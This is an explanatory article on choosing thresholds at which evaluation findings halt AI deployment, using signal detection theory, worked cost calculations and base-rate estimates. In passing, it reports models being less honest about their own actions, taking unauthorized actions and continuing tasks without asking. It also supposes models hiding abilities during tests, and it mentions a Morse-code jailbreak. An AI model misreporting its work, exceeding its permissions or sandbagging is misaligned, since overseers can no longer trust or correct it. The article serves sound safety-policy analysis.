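# Setting thresholds for when an evaluation finding should halt an AI model's deployment

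## What does it mean for an evaluation finding to halt a deployment?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before they release it. Testers look for abilities that could help someone do great harm, bad behaviour by the model itself, and weaknesses in the safeguards around it. Any result of these tests is an *evaluation finding*, such as a benchmark score, an expert's success in misusing the model, or an instance of the model doing something it had no permission to do. Many findings don't affect the launch, but some are bad enough for the developer to stop it, and the industry has no settled rule for deciding which.

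A company may decide to halt a deployment very late. In September 2026, OpenAI was days or weeks from launching GPT-6.1 Astra when its researchers found that the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to continue a task without asking the user (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI dropped the release even though the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks on its own. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) states at the top that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

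Anyone deciding whether an evaluation finding should halt a deployment has a *cutoff* in mind, even if they haven't written it down. If higher test results are worse, the developer halts the model when its result is at or above the cutoff. The developer will hold back safe models if the cutoff is very low, and will eventually deploy a harmful one if it is very high.

### What the tests measure

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, or can help a person do, when testers try hard to draw the ability out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives an example in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps in a simulated biological attack, with and without access to the model. The testers measure how much access raises the success rate. If 5 in 100 novices succeeded without the model and 20 in 100 succeeded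 with it (invented figures), the finding would be an *uplift* of 15 percentage points.

A developer that hopes to launch a model uses *rule-out tests* to try to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A model can fail such a test without having the ability. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its coming Astra model. More than three weeks passed before it concluded that Astra had the ability. Passing a rule-out test is also weak evidence that the ability is absent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, current tests generally cannot establish that a model lacks a particular harmful ability or tendency. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety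 Research Priorities* (2025), gave the same warning.

That earlier edition also explains that testers need to assess more than capabilities, because they cannot judge how likely an ability is to cause harm without knowing how inclined the system is to use it. A *propensity evaluation* measures this inclination when nobody has asked the model to misbehave. The findings against GPT-6.1 Astra were of this kind. For the earlier Astra model, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent and counted how often the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags as for the preceding model.

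A *safeguard evaluation* measures whether a model's protections hold up under attack. These include its trained refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of its activity. Testers act as attackers and look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request that get around the refusals. The 2025 Consensus describes a system that reliably gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release, so any safeguard testing the developer did beforehand had missed it.

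How much weight each evaluation deserves depends on who would do the harm. A terrorist using a chatbot needs a capable model and a gap in its safeguards, and the model's own inclinations matter mostly through how firmly it refuses. But an AI agent could break into a server without anyone telling it to. In that case, the propensity evaluation matters most, along with any monitoring that might catch the agent while it is doing this.

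### What the thresholds measure

A threshold is a cutoff that a developer or a government sets before the results come in. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, explains what thresholds are for. Protections against biological or cyber attack can take a lot of time and money to build, so a developer needs to know early which findings will call for them. A written threshold also lets people inside and outside the company hold it to account. Without one, developers are likely to make ad hoc decisions, weighing the benefits and risks afresh each time. The Forum represents the companies that the thresholds would bind, and its description is correspondingly mild. It treats crossing a threshold as a sign that a model needs closer inspection and in some cases stronger safeguards, but not as enough by itself to halt deployment.

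The lines differ in what they measure.

A *compute threshold* is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can check that number, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, and the Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Anthropic has since added to the evidence against relying on compute by disclosing that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

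A related proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would tie limits partly to *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that this measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could gain considerable dangerous skill in that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

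A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, such as being able to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Safety policies use this kind of threshold most. Capabilities are more directly related to harm than compute is, and testers can measure them more easily than risk. But a capability threshold doesn't account for who will have access to the model or what obstacles they would face in causing harm.

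A *risk threshold* accounts for those things. It limits the estimated probability and severity of harm, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers have almost none of the long failure records that aviation can calculate from, and the Forum regards risk thresholds as the most direct basis for a decision but hard to use at present. Meta has tried an intermediate approach, *outcome thresholds*, in which it names intolerable events and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them.

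Lastly, a *safeguard threshold* sets how well the protections must perform. For example, it might require that a team of skilled attackers fail to find a general-purpose jailbreak within a fixed number of hours.

The same model can cross some of these thresholds but not others. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations might raise novices' success in the simulated attack well past the agreed level. It would cross the capability threshold, even though a rule that begins at 10^26 operations would not have required testing it. If skilled attackers could break its filters in an afternoon, it would also fail the safeguard threshold. But if the company offered it only to a few hundred vetted laboratories, the estimated risk might still be under the limit, because hardly anyone dangerous could get access to it.

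### Why a dangerous capability may still lead to a release

The word "dangerous" often causes confusion because a model can have a dangerous capability without being hazardous. For a launch decision, a model is *hazardous* if releasing it as planned, with its planned safeguards, would cause severe harm. "Severe" has no standard figure, but safety policies are aimed at serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

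According to the same report, most developers put this distinction into practice with two thresholds in sequence. They first use an *enabling capability threshold* to judge whether the model could make extreme harm possible if released without extra safeguards. If it could, they use an *acceptable deployment threshold* to judge whether the model is safe enough to release with those safeguards in place. A model can therefore cross the first threshold, satisfy the second and be released without anyone having made a mistake.

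As an invented example, suppose 20 groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and full help from a certain model would raise each group's chance of success by 5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 expected successful attack a year. If safeguards block that help for 99.9% of groups, the model adds 0.001 a year, or one attack in a thousand years. If they block it for only 90%, it adds one a decade. The capability finding is the same, and correct, in all three cases, so the decision depends on the safeguard evaluation and on whether the company plans to keep the model on its own servers or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to strip out the safeguards.

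"Would cause" also implies a comparison with a world in which the model is not released, and developers disagree about what that world contains. Some measure a model's effect against a fixed date, for example what a malicious person could do in 2023. This keeps the standard steady, but it can hold back a careful developer while rivals release similar models with weaker protection. Others count only the *marginal risk*, which is what the model adds to tools that people can already get. The drawback, which the Forum calls "risk creep", is that small increases accumulate. If each new model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 10 per cent, none of them breaches a 20 per cent limit, but five in a row raise the chance by about 61 per cent. Under the marginal standard, the same model can also count as hazardous in January and safe in June because a competitor has released an equally dangerous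 model.

### What counts as a halt

A *halt* is any decision to stop or hold back a release, internal use or training because of a finding. In practice, halts are usually partial or temporary.

In the mildest form of halt, the company still launches the model, but with stronger safeguards than it had planned. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cyber capability. Added safeguards have drawbacks, though. OpenAI warned that Astra's might flag legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

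A developer can hold back more by restricting access to a limited group, often the people best placed to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, while everyone else waits. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's staged release, which began with businesses, to Anthropic's earlier restriction of its Mythos model. A developer can go further by delaying the whole launch or cancelling it outright, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

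A developer can also bar its own staff from using a model. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. This evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

An evaluation finding can also halt training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next and put its largest planned run on hold. It did so partly because of preliminary test results on Astra and partly because of a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports a similar step by Anthropic.

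A pause made out of general caution falls outside the definition. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model in November 2026 by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident or concern lay behind the decision. The delay may have been wise, but since no result triggered it, it doesn't show where Anthropic's cutoff lies.

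### Why internal use counts as deployment

In everyday speech, deployment means release to customers, but a company's own use of an unreleased model can also be risky. Treating that use as laboratory work would be roughly right for a chatbot that only answered questions, but current models write and run code, use tools and access company networks. Developers also use them to work on their successors; Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building the next version of themselves. OpenAI had for some time treated internal deployment and advanced reinforcement-learning runs as its riskiest work, because a very capable model in those settings may have access to tools, sensitive systems and outside networks all at once.

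Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. Some people at the leading companies have nonetheless proposed reserving the strongest future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

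Whether restricting a model to internal use helps depends on the finding. If testers find that a model gives users too much help with pathogens, keeping outsiders from using it removes most of the danger. If they find that it deceives users and exceeds its instructions, the company's own engineers are also exposed, and their systems may be the most valuable ones the model could damage. Halting only the public launch would then leave most of the problem in place. *External deployment* (use by outsiders) and *internal deployment* (use by the developer's own staff and automated systems) therefore each need a decision.

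### The four outcomes

If we ignore partial measures for now, the decision is whether to halt or release the model, and the model is either hazardous or not. This gives four possible outcomes, whose names come from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics and psychology that deals with telling signals from noise.

| | The model is hazardous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer halts it** | Hit: the halt prevents severe harm | False alarm: users lose a safe and useful model, and the developer loses time and money |
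| **The developer releases it** | Miss: severe harm follows | Correct pass: users get the benefits |

The columns concern the model together with its release plan, so a halt can be a false alarm even when testers are right about a dangerous capability, if the planned safeguards would have prevented the harm. A release can also be a miss when testers correctly find that the model lacks the ability they tested for, but it does harm in some way they had not thought to test.

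The columns also concern what would happen if the model were released, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. A reckless release that does no harm by luck counts as a correct pass, so one harmless launch is poor evidence that the cutoff was in the right place. Misses tend to come to light eventually, but halts are harder to judge because stopping a release also stops anyone from seeing what it would have done. A restricted release provides some evidence if the first users run into trouble, while a full halt provides none. A developer that has stopped ten models and seen no disaster therefore cannot tell whether those halts were ten hits or ten false alarms.

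## Where should the cutoff lie, according to signal detection theory?

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar. During the Second World War, engineers needed to know how well their equipment distinguished enemy planes from random interference. In 1954, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a formula for the best cutoff. Psychologists adopted the theory to study how people detect faint sounds and dim lights, and Green and Swets set it out in a 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

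The theory has much wider uses. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, argued that a radiologist looking for cancer, a technician looking for cracks in an aircraft wing and a guard looking for explosives in luggage all have to answer yes or no from ambiguous evidence, when one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other. A developer with a worrying evaluation finding has the same problem.

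### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a developer combines its test results into a single score, with higher scores worse. Safe models won't all get the same score, because the models differ and because the testers' luck and effort vary. Plotting the scores of many safe models would give something like a bell curve. Hazardous models would produce another bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap, so a middling score could have come from either kind of model, and no cutoff can prevent every mistake.

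By convention, the average safe model scores 0, and scores are measured in standard deviations, a standard measure of spread. The average hazardous model's score is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the test's *sensitivity*. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the test is useless. If d′ is 1.5, a randomly chosen hazardous model outscores a randomly chosen safe one about 86% of the time, rising to about 98% if d′ is 3.

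*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) gives d′ values of about 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasting, and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Most diagnostic tests in common use fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. A d′ of 1.5 would therefore be respectable for a safety evaluation, and 3 would be exceptional.

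The cutoff is a vertical line through both curves. The area under the hazardous curve to its right is the hit rate, and the area under the safe curve to its right is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line to the left raises both. With a d′ of 1.5, a cutoff of 1.5 catches 50% of hazardous models and stops 7% of safe ones. At a cutoff of 0.75 those figures are 77% and 23%, and at 0 they are 93% and 50%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff gives the test's *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar). A better test's curve bows further towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

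The curve separates how good a test is from how cautious its user is, which people often confuse. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them for cracks using ultrasound and 133 using electrical currents. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Skill varied from base to base, but Swets and colleagues also concluded that nobody controlled how much evidence each technician required before reporting a crack. The false-alarm rates of AI testing teams with no agreed cutoff could easily vary just as widely.

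A hit rate is nearly meaningless without a false-alarm rate, since halting every model would catch all the hazardous ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only the hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change. The equivalent for safety evaluations would be to run them on models already known to be harmless.

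### Deriving the best cutoff

The best cutoff minimizes expected loss. It depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of tested models that would be hazardous if released as planned. It also depends on how much worse it is to release a hazardous model than to halt it (M, the net loss from a miss) and how much worse it is to halt a safe model than to release it (F, the net loss from a false alarm).

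Kaivanto and Steel's *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (2019) uses estimates that a case of lead poisoning cost $6,159 if doctors missed it and $4,361 if they caught it. Catching the disease didn't undo all of the damage, so the net cost of a miss, M, was only the difference, $1,798. If no treatment had existed, M would have been close to zero, however terrible the disease. Similarly, M is smaller if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because halting deployment would prevent less of the harm.

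Now suppose the results are in and the probability that the model is hazardous is h. If the developer releases the model, its expected loss is h × M. If it halts the model, its expected loss is (1 − h) × F. It should therefore halt when

h × M > (1 − h) × F,

which rearranges to

h > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should halt deployment when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer should therefore halt a model that is 95% likely to be safe, because its 5% chance of being unsafe is above that cutoff.

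To turn that probability into a cutoff on the test itself, we need the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is for a hazardous model than for a safe one. On the graph, it is the height of the hazardous curve at that result divided by the height of the safe curve. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the model is hazardous after the test equal the odds before it, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The developer should therefore halt when

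likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

Call the right-hand side β. When the two bell curves have the same spread, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the test result, so the rule comes down to a single cutoff:

cutoff = d′/2 + ln(β) / d′.

The first term, d′/2, is the midpoint between the two averages, where the curves cross. That is the best place for the cutoff if β is 1, for example when half of all models are hazardous and both mistakes are equally bad. More harmful misses lower the cutoff from the midpoint, and rarer hazards raise it. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes airport baggage screeners as facing both pressures, because a missed bomb is a disaster but hardly any bags contain one. AI developers may well face both pressures too.

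### A worked case

As an illustration with invented figures (real ones are harder to find), suppose that 1 in 10 of the models a developer tests would be hazardous, that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the test has a d′ of 1.5. Then β = 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, and the cutoff is 0.75 + ln(0.45)/1.5 = 0.22. This is well below the midpoint and only slightly worse than the average safe model's result.

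Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be hazardous and 900 safe. The developer would halt 90 of the hazardous models and miss 10. It would also halt 372 of the safe models, or 41%. Only 19% of its 462 halts would be justified.

Any other cutoff would be worse, even though most alarms at this one are false. If the developer raised the cutoff to the midpoint, it would stop 168 fewer safe models, reducing losses by 168F. But it would also release about 13 more hazardous models, at 20F each, adding roughly 250F in losses. A majority of false alarms is therefore no evidence that a cutoff is too low. The calculation assumes that people keep acting on alarms after a long run of false ones, and they may not.

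The proportion of true alarms can be much lower in medicine and aviation. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for HIV screening of company employees, about 3 in 1,000 of whom had the virus. Of the people told they were infected after testing positive on both a screening test and a more accurate confirmatory test, six out of seven were not. The US aviation authorities once considered a luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. An analyst estimated that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every true one, because explosives are so rare.

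### What a better test is worth

If the developer in the worked case had a test with a d′ of 3, its best cutoff would be 1.23. That cutoff would halt 96% of hazardous models and 11% of safe ones, and half of the halted models would be hazardous. The expected cost per model tested would fall from 0.57F to 0.18F. Without a test, the expected cost per model would be 2F if the developer released everything and 0.9F if it halted everything.

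Adjusting a cutoff that is already in a sensible place achieves much less. With the weaker test, moving it from the midpoint to the best position lowers the cost only from 0.66F to 0.57F. But at a cutoff of 1.5, the weaker test misses half of all hazardous models and the cost is 1.06F, so the developer would do better to skip the testing and halt every model. Placing the cutoff precisely also matters more as tests improve. When Scurich and colleagues moved the cutoff away from its best position, costs rose more steeply for better tests.

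A better test can lead to more misses. With a d′ of only 0.5, the best policy in the worked case is to halt 97% of hazardous models and 91% of safe ones. When d′ rises to 1.5, the best policy is to release many more models, and the developer's miss rate rises from 3% to 10% even though its total costs fall by a third. Kaivanto and Steel show that whenever β differs from 1, one of the two error rates gets worse at first as sensitivity rises from a very low level. A rising miss rate after a change of tests therefore doesn't prove that a developer has become careless.

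A test is better in this sense if its results differ more between hazardous and safe models, which is easy to confuse with finding something more often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Suppose a team can get harmful output from 90% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, that result is nine times as probable for a safe model as for a hazardous one. At a base rate of 10%, the probability of hazard falls to 1.2%, well under the 4.8% at which the developer should halt deployment. Now suppose a more aggressive team succeeds against 90% of hazardous models and 85% of safe ones. If it fails, the probability of hazard falls only to 6.9%, so the developer should halt deployment despite the failed attack. The two teams have the same success rate against hazardous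 models, which is why Kaur regards attack success rate as the wrong measure of a red team's worth.

### Capping the misses instead

A company or regulator may be unwilling to assign a number to the harm of a catastrophe, or may not know how common hazardous models are. The *Neyman-Pearson rule*, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, seems to avoid both problems. It sets a maximum rate for one kind of error and makes the other as rare as possible. Scientists usually cap false alarms, most often at 5%, but capping misses is more natural for a safety decision. A rule that developers may release no more than 1% of hazardous models is easy to understand and to defend in public.

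But such a rule can stop many safe models. With a d′ of 1.5, a developer who limits misses to 1% would have to set the cutoff at −0.83, which would stop 80% of safe models. With a d′ of 3, the same limit would stop 25%. Scurich and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked how to choose airline passengers for quicker screening. With a d′ of 1, a cutoff that let only 1% of the riskier passengers into the quick lane also kept out about 90% of the low-risk ones.

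The table compares the two rules for the worked case.

| Sensitivity | Rule | Cutoff | Hits | False alarms | Share of halts that are justified | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5 | Lowest expected cost | 0.22 | 90% | 41% | 19% | 0.57F |
| d′ = 1.5 | Misses capped at 1% | −0.83 | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.74F |
| d′ = 3 | Lowest expected cost | 1.23 | 96% | 11% | 50% | 0.18F |
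| d′ = 3 | Misses capped at 1% | 0.67 | 99% | 25% | 31% | 0.25F |

The cap also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Swets and colleagues write that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure", and we can use the formula to work backwards from the cap to that structure. If 10% of models are hazardous and d′ is 1.5, a 1% cap on misses is the best policy only if a miss is about 96 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of models are hazardous, the required ratio rises to about 1,050. A regulator who chose the cap to avoid weighing the two errors would still be committed to such a ratio, without knowing its value.

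Still, the rule has an advantage when the base rate is unknown and a miss would be intolerable. The user only has to know how hazardous models score on the test, though even that may be hard to learn for a new kind of danger.

### Can anyone set a cutoff without knowing the base rate?

Philosophers of science have long debated how sure scientists must be before accepting a claim. In 1953, Richard Rudner wrote that this depends on how serious a mistake would be, so scientists should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If he is right, moral values have a place in science. Kaivanto and Steel assume he is, but complain that the debate has almost entirely ignored base rates. They think the seriousness of the errors isn't enough to determine where a cutoff should lie or whether an existing one is too strict.

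Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with tuberculosis. An American study from 1971 put the net cost of missing a case at 400 times that of a false alarm. They apply this ratio to the same test, with a d′ of 1, in two places where prevalence differs. In the United States, where they assume that 5 people in 10,000 have the disease, the best cutoff flags 1.6% of healthy people and catches 14% of cases. In the Zambian province of Lusaka, where 87 in 10,000 had it, the best cutoff flags 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of cases.

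In the worked case, lowering the base rate from 10% to 1% raises the best cutoff from 0.22 to 1.82. This reduces the false-alarm rate from 41% to 3.5%, but it also reduces the hit rate from 90% to 38%. With that base rate, test and costs, a developer would be right to use this cutoff even though it would release most of its hazardous models, which sounds reckless.

Kaivanto and Steel also discuss the 5% limit on false alarms used in many sciences. Some philosophers have called it too strict for fields such as public health, where missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument is incomplete. With a d′ of 2, the 5% limit is right if missing a true effect is ten times as bad as a false alarm and about 36 out of 37 tested hypotheses are false. If even more of them are false, the limit is too lenient.

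A defender of Rudner has a good answer to part of Kaivanto and Steel's argument. The 4.8% in the worked case depends only on the costs, so a developer can decide how sure it needs to be without knowing how common the hazard is. It then needs the base rate to work out how sure a particular test result should make it. The argument therefore applies to cutoffs stated as test scores or error rates, such as "halt if the model solves 60% of the tasks", but not to cutoffs stated as a probability of hazard. A developer could keep a published probability fixed for years, but it would have to revise a score cutoff whenever it began testing a riskier class of model.

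A developer that keeps the same cutoff when hazards become more or less common is in effect changing its values. Kaivanto and Steel point out that tuberculosis can be 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. Doctors who use the general cutoff for prisoners are acting as if prisoners' lives mattered less. Similarly, if new autonomous agents are more often hazardous than minor chatbot updates, a developer that uses one cutoff for both is treating harm from the agents as less important.

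They go too far, though, in saying that the base rate affects the cutoff much more than the costs do, because the formula multiplies the two. If hazardous models become a tenth as common, making misses about ten times as costly returns the cutoff to where it was. Base rates dominate in medicine because disease prevalence can vary a thousandfold between groups of patients while the costs stay fairly similar. For AI, estimates of the cost of a miss may vary just as widely, from an embarrassing recall to the deaths of millions.

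People are also bad at adjusting a cutoff by feel. According to Landy, people in laboratory experiments move their cutoff in the right direction when signals become rarer or mistakes more serious, but usually not far enough. They do especially badly when signals are very rare or very common. Developers therefore have good reason to calculate the cutoff, even from rough figures.

### When the assumptions fail

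The formula for the cutoff assumes that the results of hazardous and safe models scatter equally widely, which may not be true. Suppose that in the worked case the hazardous results have twice the spread of the safe ones. The curves then cross twice, and the developer should halt any model that scores above 0.35 or below −1.35. Very low scores become suspicious because safe models hardly ever produce them. We would expect this pattern if some hazardous models hid their abilities during testing. As Landy explains, the likelihood-ratio rule still holds in such cases, and for curves of any other shape, but it no longer reduces to a single cutoff.

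The assumption of a single score is harder to defend. Developers rely mostly on capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a proxy for risk. If two models are equally capable but only one has working safeguards, no cutoff on a capability score can separate the safer model from the riskier one.

If developers run many tests and halt when a model fails any of them, false alarms add up. Ten independent tests that each stop 5% of safe models would together stop about 40%. It is usually better to combine the results into one estimate, with more weight on the tests that best separate safe models from unsafe ones. Swets and colleagues did this for prostate cancer, to predict whether it had spread beyond the gland. With age alone, a patient with advanced cancer scored higher than one with contained cancer 58% of the time. Adding a blood test, a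 biopsy score and a scan raised this to 86%, equivalent to raising d′ from about 0.3 to 1.5. However, they had a large set of patients whose true condition was known from surgery, and AI developers have no comparable set of models.

Another difficulty is that a developer who knows the cutoff can keep adjusting a model until it scores just below. Attackers might similarly work out which passengers get lighter screening at American airports, so airport security makes the selection partly random. Scurich and colleagues calculated that, for a test with a d′ of 2, moderate randomness nearly doubles the expected cost of errors. For AI, keeping some of the test questions secret would probably increase that cost less.

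Finally, the basic theory divides models into hazardous and safe, as if all severe harms were equally bad. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 3% chance of causing a harm that costs 20F and a 0.1% chance of causing one that costs 1,000F. The total probability of hazard is 3.1%, so a developer using the 4.8% rule would release the model. But the expected harm is 0.03 × 20F + 0.001 × 1,000F = 1.6F, and halting the model would cost at most F, so the developer should halt it. Most of the expected harm comes from the 1,000F outcome, even though it is 30 times less likely than the other.

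## How can the costs and probabilities be estimated?

The example in the last section assumed that a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm and that 1 model in 10 was hazardous. Both numbers were invented, and developers have no accepted figures to replace them. Governments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit wanted agreed limits on severe risk, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has yet published an authoritative set. Researchers have, however, begun to estimate the inputs.

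### The cost of a miss

For misuse, risk modellers usually multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, did this for cybercrime, using the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. For ransomware attacks on companies, they assumed that 50,000 happen each year without AI, that the model adds 10%, that 60% of the added attacks succeed and that each success costs $4 million. The estimated damage is therefore 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. With nine other kinds of attack included, they estimated a total of $67.9 billion if the public can use the model on Anthropic's servers, $135.8 billion if Anthropic publishes the weights, and $0.32 billion if it admits only vetted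 customers.

These figures are rough. The starting point, the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the adjustments for each kind of release are guesses. A bigger problem is that the calculation would still give $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack. Most of the total comes from phishing, other scams and common malware, and the simulation's result doesn't affect those estimates. So the calculation is a poor guide to how much worse it would be to release Mythos than an older model.

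The cost also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. It can shut off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. If the yearly rates above held steady, a public release that the developer withdrew after a month would cost about $5.7 billion, while published weights that criminals used for three years would cost $407 billion, or 72 times as much. Withdrawal does nothing about a pathogen that someone has already made, and the developer first has to notice that its model is responsible.

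### The cost of a false alarm

Lost revenue is the easiest part of this cost to measure, but it overstates the loss to society if customers switch to a rival's model. It may understate the loss if they have no substitute, because people often value a product at more than its price. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that shipping regulators have used company revenue to estimate benefits, but doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

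The threshold also depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $200 million a week, and releasing it if it were hazardous would cost $24 billion (invented figures). A needless delay of six weeks costs $1.2 billion, so a missed hazard costs 20 times as much, and the developer should delay if the probability of hazard is above 4.8%. Needlessly cancelling the model a year before its successor is ready costs $10.4 billion, so the developer should cancel only if the probability is above 30%. The 4.8% threshold assumes that six weeks is long enough to fix the problem, since otherwise the delay only postpones the harm.

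A halt may also leave defenders without a tool for finding and repairing weaknesses. Anterola and colleagues' main estimate leaves out the benefit of this defensive use. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from scams and common malware, their estimate would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. A developer can subtract the benefit from the cost of a miss or add it to the cost of a false alarm, but doing both would count it twice.

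People probably underestimate the cost of false alarms because the victims are hard to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece about drug regulation, argues that newspapers write about patients killed by a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". Similarly, a hospital that gets hacked will rarely learn that a withheld model would have found the flaw the hackers used.

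### The base rate

A new kind of model has no track record, and a clean record for earlier models is only weak evidence that it is safe. If a developer had released 30 models without severe harm, the rate of hazardous models could still be as high as 9.5%, since at that rate 30 harmless releases in a row would happen 5% of the time. The earlier models were also less capable, so the next one may be more likely to be hazardous than any of them.

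When there is no record of past incidents to count, modellers estimate the probability of harm from the factors that contribute to it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per success. For an attack on a small business, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. They discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and sampled from them thousands of times to get a range for the total harm.

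The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about chances of success. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of numbers and amounts were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. Because the four factors are multiplied together, being off by a factor of two in each can make the result off by a factor of sixteen. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

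Risk is even harder to estimate for biological attacks than for cybercrime, where modellers can check some of their estimates against breach reports and known software flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that Anterola and colleagues found no usable base rate, and they declined to give a figure for expected harm. Experts can estimate a hypothetical group's chance of success, but nobody can check those estimates against real events.

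### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries use numerical limits. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. In Britain's nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

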